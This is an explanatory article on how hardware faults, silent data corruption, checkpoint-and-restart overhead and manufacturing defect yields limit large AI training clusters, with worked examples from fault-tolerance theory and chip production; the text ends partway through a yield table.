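# Hardware faults and physical failures as limits on large AI systems

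## How computing depends on physical parts

A hardware fault is a physical flaw or disturbance in equipment, such as a badly made transistor, a wire that has thinned with use, or a stray particle that upsets a memory cell. Faults can stop a computer or make it give wrong answers while it appears to work normally. Large artificial intelligence systems depend on many parts working together. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion adjustable numbers (its parameters), on 16,000 accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, a team at Google (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption, typical among software engineers, that chips always compute correctly. The team also rejects the more cautious assumption that a hardware error will at least crash the program.

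### From a matrix to an electric charge

Most of the computation in training or running a language model is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To compute each entry of the result, the machine multiplies the numbers in a row of one matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of another and adds the products. If the row has 4,096 numbers, each entry takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 additions, and the result may have millions of entries. The researcher writes all this as one line of code and assumes the result is correct apart from rounding error.

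That line depends on a program, called a kernel, that splits the tables into tiles and distributes them among the chip's cores. The kernel's programmer relies on the processor's instructions working as the manual describes, so that an add instruction does add. Inside the chip, a fixed network of logic gates does the adding. A gate is a small circuit that takes in one or two bits and outputs one; an AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The network's designer relies on every gate settling before the chip's clock ticks, because at the tick small storage cells record whatever is on the wires, even if some gates haven't settled.

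A gate, in turn, consists of a few transistors, which are switches that connect its output wire to the supply voltage or to ground. The gate's designer relies on those switches opening and closing within a known time and not leaking current when they are off. A wire represents 1 when enough electric charge has gathered on it to raise its voltage past a threshold, and 0 when the charge has drained away. Transistors slow down with age, and *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching defective processors, describes how designers usually allow for this by leaving a margin of voltage and speed.

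### How two and two can make six

A circuit can produce a wrong sum when it has no timing margin left. *Machine Learning Attack and Defense on Voltage Over-scaling-based Lightweight Authentication* (2018) describes an example in an adder with two binary columns, the ones and the twos. Each column adds two bits and a carry from the column to its right, then produces a sum bit and a carry to the column on its left. The clock ticks every 10 units of time. In the ones column, the signal that produces the carry must pass through two gates, which take 6 and 5 units, so it arrives after 11 units, 1 unit too late.

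Suppose the ones column adds 1, 0 and an incoming carry of 1. The sum is 2, so the column should write 0 and carry 1. At the tick, that carry is still one unit of time away from the twos column, which receives a 0 instead. The adder's next task is 2 + 2, or 10 + 10 in binary. The ones column now adds only zeros and should carry nothing, but at the next tick the wire holds the late 1 from the previous sum. The twos column therefore adds 1 + 1 + 1, and the adder outputs 110 (six) instead of 100 (four).

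Suppose the slower gate took only 4 units when the chip was new, so the carry arrived after 9 units and every sum was right. The wire now takes longer to charge, either because one of the gate's transistors has weakened and passes less current, or because a transistor that should be off has begun to leak and drains some of the charge as it builds up. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in GPUs, the graphics processors that serve as accelerators. Partial damage to a transistor or a wire adds a small delay, which uses up the timing margin, and the circuit records a wrong value. The program has no bug, since its source code contains the correct instruction to add 2 and 2.

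Most sums on such an adder would still be correct, because most pairs of numbers never need the slow path. *Privacy Leakages in Approximate Adders* (2018) simulated 32-bit adders at different clock speeds. In the simplest design, where each column needs the carry from the one before, 1 percent of sums were wrong at a clock period of 653 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Cutting the errors from 5 percent to 1 percent required lengthening the clock period by 127 picoseconds in this design but only 20 in two faster ones, because the simple adder has many long carry paths that few inputs use. The size of an error depends on where the late carry occurs. *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (2016) gives an example of an adder whose only fault is a clock that runs too fast. One late carry makes the answer 16 too high, and another makes it 96 too low.

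*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a data-dependent error of this sort on a working server at Facebook. One core of one processor, core 59, computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly computed 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. The application used this calculation to work out file sizes and skipped files of size zero, so files went missing from a database. The server's logs showed no errors. To find the cause, engineers had to trace the calculation from Scala, the application's language, through an intermediate code to 430,000 lines of machine-level instructions.

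### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. The defect in core 59 is a fault, which is the cause of an error. The zero it produced is an error, a wrong value inside the system, and the missing files are a failure, a wrong or absent service that a user can notice. A fault may lie dormant until some input activates it, as the exponent 53 did and 52 did not. Many errors never lead to a failure, since a later step may overwrite the wrong value or never use it. When a component fails, the larger system that contains it has a fault, so a dead GPU is a failure to the technician who maintains it and a fault to the team running a training job on 16,000 GPUs.

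Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault stays in the device; the simplest kind is a wire stuck at 0 or 1 regardless of the input. Tyagi and colleagues trace permanent faults to defects that factory tests miss (test escapes), weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. An intermittent fault, like the one in the slow adder, is a lasting flaw that shows only under some conditions, such as a certain voltage, temperature or clock speed. A transient fault is a temporary disturbance in a working device. For example, a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging frees charge in the silicon, which flips a bit. Rerunning the calculation corrects a transient error, but a chip with a lasting flaw will make errors again. Usage varies, and Avižienis and colleagues apply "intermittent" to transient physical faults and to software bugs that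 are hard to reproduce.

*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering interrupted training runs, describes three possible outcomes once an error reaches the software. The error may have no effect, it may crash or freeze the program, or the program may keep running and produce a wrong result without warning, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). A crash wastes time, but operators know it happened.

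### What error-correcting codes protect

Memory can be protected against flipped bits with error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits stored alongside the data that let the hardware work out what has changed. One of the most widely used versions, according to *Reliable Associative Lookup in Content-Addressable Memory* (2026), corrects one wrong bit and detects two. *Strix* (2026), a design for more reliable AI chips, shows how this works. Each bit in a word has a position number, written in binary. One check bit records whether there is an odd or even number of ones among the positions whose number ends in 1. A second does the same for positions with a 1 in the second-to-last digit, and so on, and a final check covers the whole word. If bit 3 (binary 011) flips, the first two group checks fail and the other group checks pass, which identifies the position as 011. If two bits flip, group checks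 fail but the overall check passes, so the hardware can flag the word as bad but cannot repair it.

The formula in *Strix* gives 8 extra bits for error correction in a 64-bit word. A code that repairs two wrong bits needs 14 extra bits, which add 21.9 percent to storage. NVIDIA lists single-bit correction among the memory features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, along with ways to contain errors that the code cannot correct and to retire damaged memory.

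These checks protect bits that should stay the same, but an adder produces new ones. When the faulty adder outputs 6, the memory computes check bits for 6 and stores them correctly, so every later check passes. A transient arithmetic error is even harder to catch because, as *TrainSDC* (2026) points out, the next calculation keeps no trace of it. At ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) examined GPUs they knew were miscalculating and found no correlation between the ECC error counts and the corruption.

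Some arithmetic circuits have a residue check, which compares remainders. When divided by 3, the sum of 2 and 2 should leave 1, but 6 leaves 0, so the check would have caught the bad sum above. Mitra and colleagues list alarms from such checks among the ways Google finds defective chips. But Dixit and colleagues report that protection varies from block to block within a processor, and the surest remedy, doing every calculation twice, uses a lot of chip area and energy.

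### A training run and its shared arithmetic

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until its predictions improve, and a large run divides that work among thousands of accelerators that work in step. In the simplest arrangement, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and reads a different batch of text. It uses that batch to compute a gradient, a list of the changes to each parameter that would most improve the predictions. The groups then exchange their gradients over the network, average them and apply the same update to every copy before the next step begins. If one accelerator fails, all the others therefore have to stop, because they need its share of the work to continue. An accelerator that miscalculates can do more damage, because its gradient enters the average and alters every copy of the model. In a 2025 account of its own clusters, Meta describes how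 machines exchange corrupted gradients as if they were correct, so that training seems to advance but the model does not improve. Operators limit the work lost to failures by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, and restarting from it, but a checkpoint saved after the corruption began will also be corrupted.

Two runs of the same training may give different results even on healthy machines, so comparing runs is not a reliable way to catch a bad accelerator. Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Because sums are rounded to fit this form, the order of addition can change the total. In a format with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If the two fours are added first, the sum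 is 1230 + 8, or 1238, which rounds to 1240. Two machines can therefore get different totals from the same numbers without either making a mistake. In a more extreme test, described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines repeatedly shuffled and added eight numbers whose true sum is zero and got 102 different totals.

Chips do not reorder their sums at random. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a single GPU and got the same bits every time. The order can change when the software splits up the work differently, as with a new batch size, or when an operation has cores add to a shared total as each one finishes. In a cluster, the network can also affect the order. A failed network card can lead the communication software to combine gradients along another route. When Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration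 over five network layouts, the model's measured progress differed between them.

A difference between two runs of the same computation is evidence of a fault only if engineers have fixed the order of every operation. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used a compiler that fixes the order of instructions, and confirmed that all fifteen of their healthy machines then gave identical results for the same computation. They could therefore attribute any difference on a suspect machine to its hardware. Engineers call this method deterministic replay.

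### Four claims about faults and AI

A 2023 talk by the engineer Bryan Cantrill influenced the debate about hardware and the future of AI. People in this debate often conflate four claims, one of which is that faults make AI unreliable. Whether they do depends on how often working machines produce wrong values, which researchers can estimate from the records of large clusters, and on how much a wrong value harms a model, which they can test by deliberately corrupting the model's arithmetic.

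Hardware faults cap the size of AI systems only if failures arrive faster than operators can recover from them. Other things equal, a cluster with twice as many parts has about twice as many failures, but a run can lose a machine every few hours and still finish. Testing the claim that faults set a ceiling therefore requires comparing the rates of failure and recovery, since a count of failures alone is not enough.

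The claim that AI cannot do physical engineering is about how well AI can do an engineer's work, such as finding out why a new circuit board will not start. The way to test the claim is to give AI systems real boards and instruments. It is unrelated to the chips the AI runs on, because a model could run on flawless hardware and still be very bad at this work.

Finally, some people hold that factories and experiments limit how fast AI can progress. They can grant that an AI might be a superb engineer, but a silicon wafer still spends months in a factory, and a wear test takes as long as the wear it measures. The relevant evidence is how long each physical step takes and how much of that time better designs or predictions could save. Someone could accept this claim and reject the other three.

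## What theory says about reliable computing with faulty parts

A computer can give reliable answers even if its parts sometimes fail, as long as the failures are rare enough and independent of one another. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) first proved this in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He considered a network of simple switching parts, each with the same small probability of giving the wrong output every time it operates, and looked for a way to connect them so that errors would not accumulate as a calculation got longer.

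### Three copies and a vote

The simplest method is to run three copies of a calculation and take the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³. If each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time.

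That figure assumes a perfect voter, but in von Neumann's network the voter is also unreliable. If it gives the wrong output with probability v, the error rate after the vote is v + (1 − 2v)(3p² − 2p³). A long computation needs many rounds of voting, each using the results of the last. With v at 1 percent, an initial error rate of 20 percent falls to 11 percent after one round, 4.4 after two and 1.6 after three, then settles just above 1 percent. With v at 20 percent, an initial error rate of 10 percent rises to 22, 27 and 31 percent over three rounds and approaches 50 percent, which is no better than a coin toss.

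To find the boundary between these two cases, von Neumann looked for error rates that a round of voting leaves unchanged. One is always 50 percent. The others are ½(1 ± √((1 − 6v)/(1 − 2v))), which are separate values only when v is below one sixth, or about 17 percent. Below that boundary, errors settle at the smaller value, which is always above v because the last voter can make a correct result wrong and no later voter can correct it.

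Voting can only correct a result, so a machine also needs steps that compute new ones. A part that combines three different signals may give a wrong output if any one of them is wrong. If the part itself fails with probability v and each signal is wrong with probability p, its error rate can be as high as v + 3p. Von Neumann alternated computing steps with voting steps, and his proof that this could work held only for v below 0.73 percent. Each extra step in the longest chain of operations also tripled the number of parts. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which von Neumann estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

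A second design, called multiplexing, needs much less hardware. It carries each bit on a bundle of wires and reads the bundle as 1 if at least 93 percent of the wires carry a 1, or as 0 if at most 7 percent do. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which corrects most of the wires that disagree with the majority. This works for v below 1.07 percent. With v at 0.5 percent, the chance that an operation malfunctions falls from about 3 percent with 1,000 wires per bundle to about 3 in 10 billion with 10,000. Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. It would need 14,000 wires in place of each single wire, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time.

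Modern chips need far less redundancy because their gates are far more reliable than the theory requires. An adder with 150 gates, each wrong 1 percent of the time, would finish a sum without a gate error only 22 percent of the time. A chip that adds correctly all day must therefore have gate error rates well below von Neumann's thresholds. Its designers can limit redundancy to where it helps most, such as the 8 check bits that protect 64 bits of memory.

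### Thresholds and costs in later theorems

Later mathematicians quantified the redundancy that von Neumann's approach requires. According to Krishna and Zémor (2025), in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, Dobrushin and Ortyukov and, separately, Pippenger proved that any circuit of size V, measured as the number of bits multiplied by the number of time steps, can be replaced by a fault-tolerant circuit of size at most proportional to V log V. The redundancy needed per operation therefore grows at most in proportion to log V. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion only doubles the upper bound on redundancy per operation.

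*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists the known noise thresholds for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. The threshold is the gate error rate below which reliable computation is possible. For three-input gates, Hajek and Weller raised it from von Neumann's 0.73 percent to one sixth, or about 16.7 percent. For two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, Evans and Pippenger found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 percent.

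Above a certain error rate, no arrangement of gates can compute reliably. A noisy gate passes on only part of the information in its inputs, so a signal fades as it goes through more layers, and extra copies can make up the loss only if each gate takes in enough of them. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts how Evans and Schulman used this idea to show that reliable computation with k-input gates is impossible once the error rate exceeds (1 − 1/√k)/2. For three-input gates the limit is about 21 percent, not far above the 17 percent at which von Neumann's voting fails. Stored data fades too. Gács (1986) points out that a computer with unreliable parts must keep repairing its stored data while it computes, which takes a great deal of parallel hardware.

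Krishna and Zémor ask whether the logarithmic factor could disappear, so that the overhead of protection stays a fixed multiple however large the machine becomes. They consider machines that compute directly on data encoded with an error-correcting code. They prove that a linear code, the kind engineers normally use, cannot combine three properties: keeping a fixed share of its bits for data, tolerating ever more errors as it grows, and letting the machine operate on any chosen bit in a fixed number of steps. A designer who wants compact storage and strong protection may therefore have to accept slower operations.

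### Checking a matrix product with sums

A calculation whose result can be checked with little work doesn't need protection at every gate, and matrix multiplication is one example. Multiplying a matrix by a column of ones, written **1**, adds up the numbers in each row. Because matrix products can be grouped in any way, (AB)**1** = A(B**1**). The left side requires multiplying A by B in full and then adding up each row. The right side requires adding up each row of B and then multiplying A by the resulting column, which takes far less work. If the two sides differ, something went wrong. Multiplying on the left by a row of ones tests the columns in the same way.

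Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, turned this identity into a method for correcting errors. They add a row of column totals to the bottom of A and a column of row totals to the side of B. The product then has an extra row and an extra column, which hold the column and row totals expected of its other entries.

The matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] have the product [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of the product should add up to 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, so the columns of the product should add up to 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72. If a faulty circuit returns 58 instead of 50, row 2 adds up to 101 instead of 93, and column 2 adds up to 80 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column cross, and both totals are 8 too high,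 so subtracting 8 restores the correct 50.

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The row test adds about 67 million, or 0.05 percent, though moving the extra data also takes time. Huang and Abraham compare their method with running three copies, which can protect any calculation but adds two or three times the original hardware.

The method can fail if there are several errors. If the faulty machine returned [[27, 14], [35, 58]], all four entries would be wrong by 8, yet every row and column would have the right total. Huang and Abraham therefore assume that only one processor is faulty at a time, and divide the work so that each processor computes only one or a few entries. The test also cannot catch bad inputs. If a number in A was wrong when both sides of the equation used it, the two sides will be equal even though the answer is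 wrong.

### Why low precision blurs the test

With whole numbers, any difference between the two sides signals an error. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the test needs a tolerance. Huang and Abraham allowed for one and warned that large rounding errors could cause false alarms.

The problem is much worse in the formats that AI developers use. Language models usually train in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so storing a number in that range shifts it by up to 0.25. If a row of the product has 4,096 such entries and the shifts are random, they mostly cancel out, but their total is still typically about 9. An error of 8 in one entry, like the one in the example, would be hard to distinguish from this rounding error. A tolerance tight enough to catch it would constantly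 raise false alarms on healthy machines.

Accelerators multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the running totals in float32, which has 24 significant binary digits, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. To keep rounding from hiding faults, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, add up the rows before that last rounding. They tested this by flipping single bits in the input to a multiplication on a healthy machine. Rounding hid the faults when they summed the rounded outputs, but each fault stood out clearly when they summed the float32 totals. Their software, which ByteDance uses in production, also adjusts its tolerance during training and repeats suspicious calculations to see whether the bits match.

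Lei and colleagues also found a test for attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh the words in its context. The weights form a matrix P whose rows each add up to 1. During training, the machine multiplies the transpose of P (its rows turned into columns) by a matrix of gradients, dO, to get another, dV. This divides each row of dO among the rows of dV in proportions that add up to 1, so the column totals of dO and dV must be equal. Comparing the totals checks both this multiplication and the earlier steps that produced P, since many errors in those steps would stop its rows from adding up to 1.

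### How failures multiply and how often to save

When a part stops working altogether, the job using it loses time. Engineers measure how often this happens by the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average running time from one failure to the next. If one device fails on average once every T hours, N independent devices together average N/T failures per hour, so the MTBF of the whole cluster is T/N. If each accelerator fails on average once in five years, a job that needs 16,000 of them will stop about every 2.7 hours.

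In *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues note that the simplest mathematics assumes a constant failure rate, whereas real devices often fail at a higher rate when they are new. Over a long run, the average failure rate still grows in proportion to the number of devices.

Saving checkpoints too often wastes time, and saving them too rarely wastes more work after each failure. Let δ be the time to save, M the MTBF of the cluster and τ the working time between saves. Saving takes up a fraction of about δ/τ of the time. A failure happens on average halfway through an interval and destroys τ/2 of work, and there is one failure every M, so repeated work takes up about τ/(2M). The total loss is

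δ/τ + τ/(2M).

Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives −δ/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, so the best interval is τ = √(2δM). At that interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2δ/M). J. W. Young published the formula in 1974. It is now usually called the Young–Daly formula because Daly later refined it in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006). In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues derive the same interval but argue that operators of very large systems should choose the interval that maximizes availability.

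The table starts from M = 2.78 hours, a figure from a real training run, and shows the effect of different saving times and cluster sizes. The last column gives the total running time as a multiple of the time the same cluster would need without failures. It uses Daly's fuller formula, which allows for failures during a restart, and assumes that each restart takes five minutes.

| Devices | MTBF | Time to save | Best interval | Loss before restarts | Running time with restarts |
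|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 2.78 hours | 60 s | 18 minutes | 11% | 1.15 |
| Original number | 2.78 hours | 5 s | 5 minutes | 3% | 1.06 |
| 10 times as many | 17 minutes | 5 s | 100 s | 10% | 1.49 |
| 100 times as many | 100 s | 5 s | 32 s | 32% | 28 |

Faster saving cuts the loss from 11 to 3 percent, but a tenfold increase in devices raises it to 10 percent. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe two ways to save faster. The machines can keep computing while they save, or they can make frequent, quick copies in memory and slower, less frequent ones in permanent storage for more serious failures.

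As a cluster grows, restarts come to waste more time than saving does. The time lost to saving grows with the square root of the number of devices, while the time lost to restarts at first grows in proportion to the number of devices, then much faster once failures begin to interrupt the restarts. Even if the work divides perfectly among the devices, the cluster with 10 times as many devices does only about 7 times as much work as the original, and the one with 100 times as many does only about 4 times as much. Under these assumptions, the best size is about 30 times the original, and adding devices beyond that slows the job down.

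This is a real ceiling, but it depends on how the cluster recovers. The calculation assumes that every failure stops every device and that a restart always takes five minutes. If we ignore the time spent saving checkpoints, Daly's formula puts the ceiling at the cluster size where the MTBF equals the restart time, so halving the restart time doubles the largest useful cluster. If the rest of the cluster can keep working when one machine fails, the calculation no longer applies.

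It also assumes that operators notice each failure at once, but silent errors go unnoticed at first. To limit the damage, operators need a separate test to detect these errors, such as a checksum, and checkpoints saved before the corruption began.

### When faults are not independent

Von Neumann's formula can greatly underestimate the error rate if the copies share a cause of failure. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 1 percent of the time, and a tenth of those errors have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a dip in the power supply. The majority is then wrong about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as if the errors were independent. More copies would help little, because the shared cause alone makes every copy wrong 0.1 percent of the time. Repeating a calculation on the same chip has the same weakness. Three runs of 1.1 to the power 53 on Facebook's defective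 core 59 could all have returned 0, and a majority vote would then have accepted the wrong answer.

Von Neumann recognized that in a circuit with feedback, a wrong signal can return to the part that produced it and keep the error going, which is why the multiplexing design has to shuffle its wires. He also called it "unrealistic" to assume that every part has the same constant error rate, since the rate may depend on the inputs, the part's history and its surroundings.

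One way to deal with dependent faults is to plan for the worst case. Anshu, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs*, suppose that an adversary chooses which bits to corrupt at every step, up to a limit. Simple copying protects poorly against such an adversary. A machine that keeps 1,000 copies of each of a million bits stores a billion bits, but the adversary can destroy one of the original bits by corrupting its 1,000 copies, a millionth of the total.

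Their scheme avoids this by encoding all the data together, so that no original value depends on a small group of bits that an adversary could wipe out. It arranges the numbers in a grid with many dimensions, where the numbers along every line must fit a polynomial of limited degree. A few wrong numbers on a line will not fit, so the machine can detect them, and it corrects the grid one direction at a time. The share of errors that the scheme tolerates still shrinks as the machine grows, but more slowly than any fixed power of its size. The theorem is about machines that grow without limit, and turning it into a practical chip would be a separate problem.

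Even this protection works only up to a maximum number of errors, and a power cut that stops a whole building exceeds it. Theory rules out reliable computing above a certain noise level, and a result more reliable than the last unprotected part that handles it. But it does not show that a machine must fail because it has too many imperfect parts. To know whether a particular machine will work, engineers have to measure how often its parts fail, how many fail together and how quickly it recovers.

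Engineers can reduce the number of parts that fail together by putting copies on different chips, power supplies and sites. For a job that saves checkpoints, a shared failure can be less harmful than the MTBF formula suggests, since a power cut that stops 1,000 accelerators at once interrupts the job only once. But if the only recent checkpoint was in the memory of those machines, it is lost too, and the job has to go back to an older one stored elsewhere.

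## Manufacturing records: contamination, defects and usable chips

Chips differ from one another from the day they leave the factory, whereas von Neumann's model assumes that every part is equally good and makes errors at random as it runs. Some chips have a defect that stops them from working, and others have one that only weakens them. The manufacturer has a few minutes of testing to tell both kinds from the good ones. Its records show how many chips fail, and therefore what a working chip costs and how many the company can sell, but they show much less about the chips that pass.

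### How defects get into a chip

A factory makes dozens or hundreds of identical chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is usually 300 millimetres across. Janssen (2026) describes the process in *Hungry water*, an article in a magazine from Shimadzu, a maker of water-testing instruments. Machines cover the wafer with a thin film of insulator or metal, then coat the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive resin. They project a pattern onto the resist with ultraviolet light and wash away the exposed parts. Where the resist is gone, they etch the film away or add atoms that change how the silicon conducts. They clean the wafer, sometimes polish it, and start on the next layer. The cycle repeats hundreds of times.

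A particle can do harm at almost any of these steps. If one lands on the resist above the gap between two future wires, it shades the resist beneath it. That resist stays in place and protects the metal underneath from etching, so the remaining metal joins the two wires. Elsewhere, a particle can leave a gap in a wire. The narrowest wires in a leading chip are little more than ten nanometres wide, so a speck far too small to see can span several of them. People are one source of particles. Kim explains in *Complete Prevention of External Contamination in Semiconductor Processes* that workers wear full-body suits to keep in the dust their bodies shed, and that the suits also block static electricity.

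Metal impurities such as iron and copper can spread through hot silicon and give charge a path through junctions that should block it. They can also weaken the thin insulator that separates a transistor's control electrode from the silicon. A few metal atoms may leave a transistor working but leaky. Contaminated chemicals and rinse water bring in metals and can also leave a residue that stops the next film from sticking or the resist from developing properly.

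Pattern errors can occur without foreign material. *Overcoming BEOL Patterning Challenges at the 3-NM Node*, an article by the equipment maker Lam Research, covers two kinds: misplaced edges and lines of varying width. If a vertical connection only partly overlaps the wire below it, current has to flow through a smaller contact. The connection may fail, or it may delay the signal, as with the late carry in the faulty adder. A wire that is too thin is also slower, and it wears out sooner because the same current flows through less metal.

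Factories inspect wafers between steps and test each chip electrically at the end. Engineers plot the failures on a map of the wafer, and the pattern is often a clue to the cause. *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026), a paper on software that drafts failure reports, draws on a collection of 811,457 wafer maps from a real production line. The failures in that collection form clusters at the centre, rings, patches at the edge, and random scatter. A ring can point to uneven etching, and a cluster at the centre to too much polishing.

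### From defect density to yield

Yield is the share of chips that work well enough to sell. The simplest way to predict it starts from the defect density D, the average number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre. Divide a chip of area A into n tiny squares. Each has a probability AD/n of containing a flaw, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares shrink, this approaches the Poisson yield formula:

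Y = exp(−AD).

A large accelerator chip has an area of about 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², each chip has an average of 0.8 defects, and the yield is about 45 percent. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 such chips, of which 29 would work. A chip half the size would have a yield of 67 percent.

The formula assumes that defects occur independently, that their density is the same everywhere, and that a defect anywhere on a chip ruins it. Engineers can correct for the last assumption by counting only the area where a defect would do harm. The other two are wrong for wafers where defects form rings and clusters. Clustering raises the yield for a given average density, because several defects on one chip ruin only that chip. If half of all wafers had no defects and the other half had 0.2 per cm², the average would still be 0.1, but the yield would be 60 percent instead of 45.

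The negative binomial model allows for this. It assumes that density is roughly constant within a chip but varies from chip to chip according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a mean of D and a shape parameter α. Averaging exp(−AD) over that curve gives

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α).

A small α means strong clustering. When α is 2, the yield of the 8 cm² chip is 51 percent, and as α grows, the yield approaches the Poisson figure. The factory has to estimate α from its own wafers, so an outsider who knows only the average defect density can't calculate the yield exactly.

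### Chips that work with broken parts

Most of an accelerator chip is made up of repeated blocks, such as cores and memory banks. If the design includes spare blocks, the manufacturer can switch off a defective one and still sell the chip. Suppose repeated blocks make up 80 percent of the 8 cm² chip and there are enough spares. Only the remaining 1.6 cm² must be free of defects, so the yield rises to exp(−0.16), or about 85 percent. The wafer then produces 55 usable chips instead of 29, which nearly halves the silicon cost per chip.

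A few spares are enough at this defect density. The repeated blocks contain 0.64 defects on average, so one spare raises the yield to 74 percent, two raise it to 83 and three to almost 85. After testing, the manufacturer typically blows tiny fuses on the chip to record which blocks are bad. In a memory bank, the same method redirects requests from a broken row of cells to a spare row.

NVIDIA's H100, the accelerator that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, has an area of 8.14 cm². The full design has 144 of the cores that NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, but the version for large servers has 132 switched on. Even a chip with no defects has 12 switched off, because all chips of this version have to meet the same specification. Twelve is far more than a mature process should need for defects alone. The extra margin helps while a process is new, and lets the manufacturer leave out cores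 that work but are slow or use too much power.

Cerebras, an American chip company, takes this much further by making a single chip out of most of a wafer. Its third version has an area of 462 cm², so at 0.1 defects per cm² it would contain 46 defects on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10²⁰. Cerebras divides the wafer into about 970,000 cores of about 0.05 mm² each and uses 900,000 of them. Extra links between neighbouring cores carry data around the broken ones, so programs can still be written for a regular grid. Because the cores are so small, a typical defect disables about a millionth of the chip, compared with one core in 144 on an H100.

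Another way to build a large processor is to join several dies, or unpackaged chips. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, plans to start producing packages with about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory in 2028. If manufacturers joined ten untested dies that each had an 85 percent chance of working, all ten would work in only 20 percent of packages. Manufacturers therefore test dies before joining them. New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* (2026) reports that TSMC's yield for this kind of packaging is above 98 percent, so few packages are lost in the joining itself.

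Manufacturing defects therefore do not set a fixed limit on the size of a processor, as long as it can still work when any one small part is defective. But some circuits, such as those that distribute power or the clock signal, have no spare, and a short circuit in one of them can still ruin the whole chip.

### Defect densities of leading processes

Chip manufacturers rarely publish defect densities, but in 2024 Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, gave a figure below 0.4 defects per cm² for 18A, the company's newest process (Tom's Hardware, *Intel says defect density at 18A is 'healthy'*, 2024). Outside analysts estimated that by July 2026 the figure had probably fallen to the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 range typical of mature processes, according to TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed,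 report claims*, considered Intel "still not out of the woods."

Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* cites a reported defect density of 0.5 for Intel's next process, 14A, in June 2026 and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that the density was falling faster than for any process since 22nm, a process about 16 years older. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) relays a caution that inspection has improved since 22nm, so Intel may now count different things as defects.

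TSMC has published defect density curves for its processes without giving the values. In April 2025 it showed that N2, its 2nm process, had a lower defect density two quarters before mass production than its three predecessors had at the same stage (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*). Mass production began in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC says yields have improved faster than they did at 3nm, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

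The table applies the formulas to the 8 cm² chip, at defect densities in the range reported for Intel's processes, to estimate the yield of a large accelerator. These are not Intel's actual yields, since its first 18A product is a much smaller processor for personal computers.

| Defects per cm² | Yield without spares (Poisson) | Yield without spares (clustered, α = 2) | Yield with ample spares (Poisson) |
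|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 15% | 53% |
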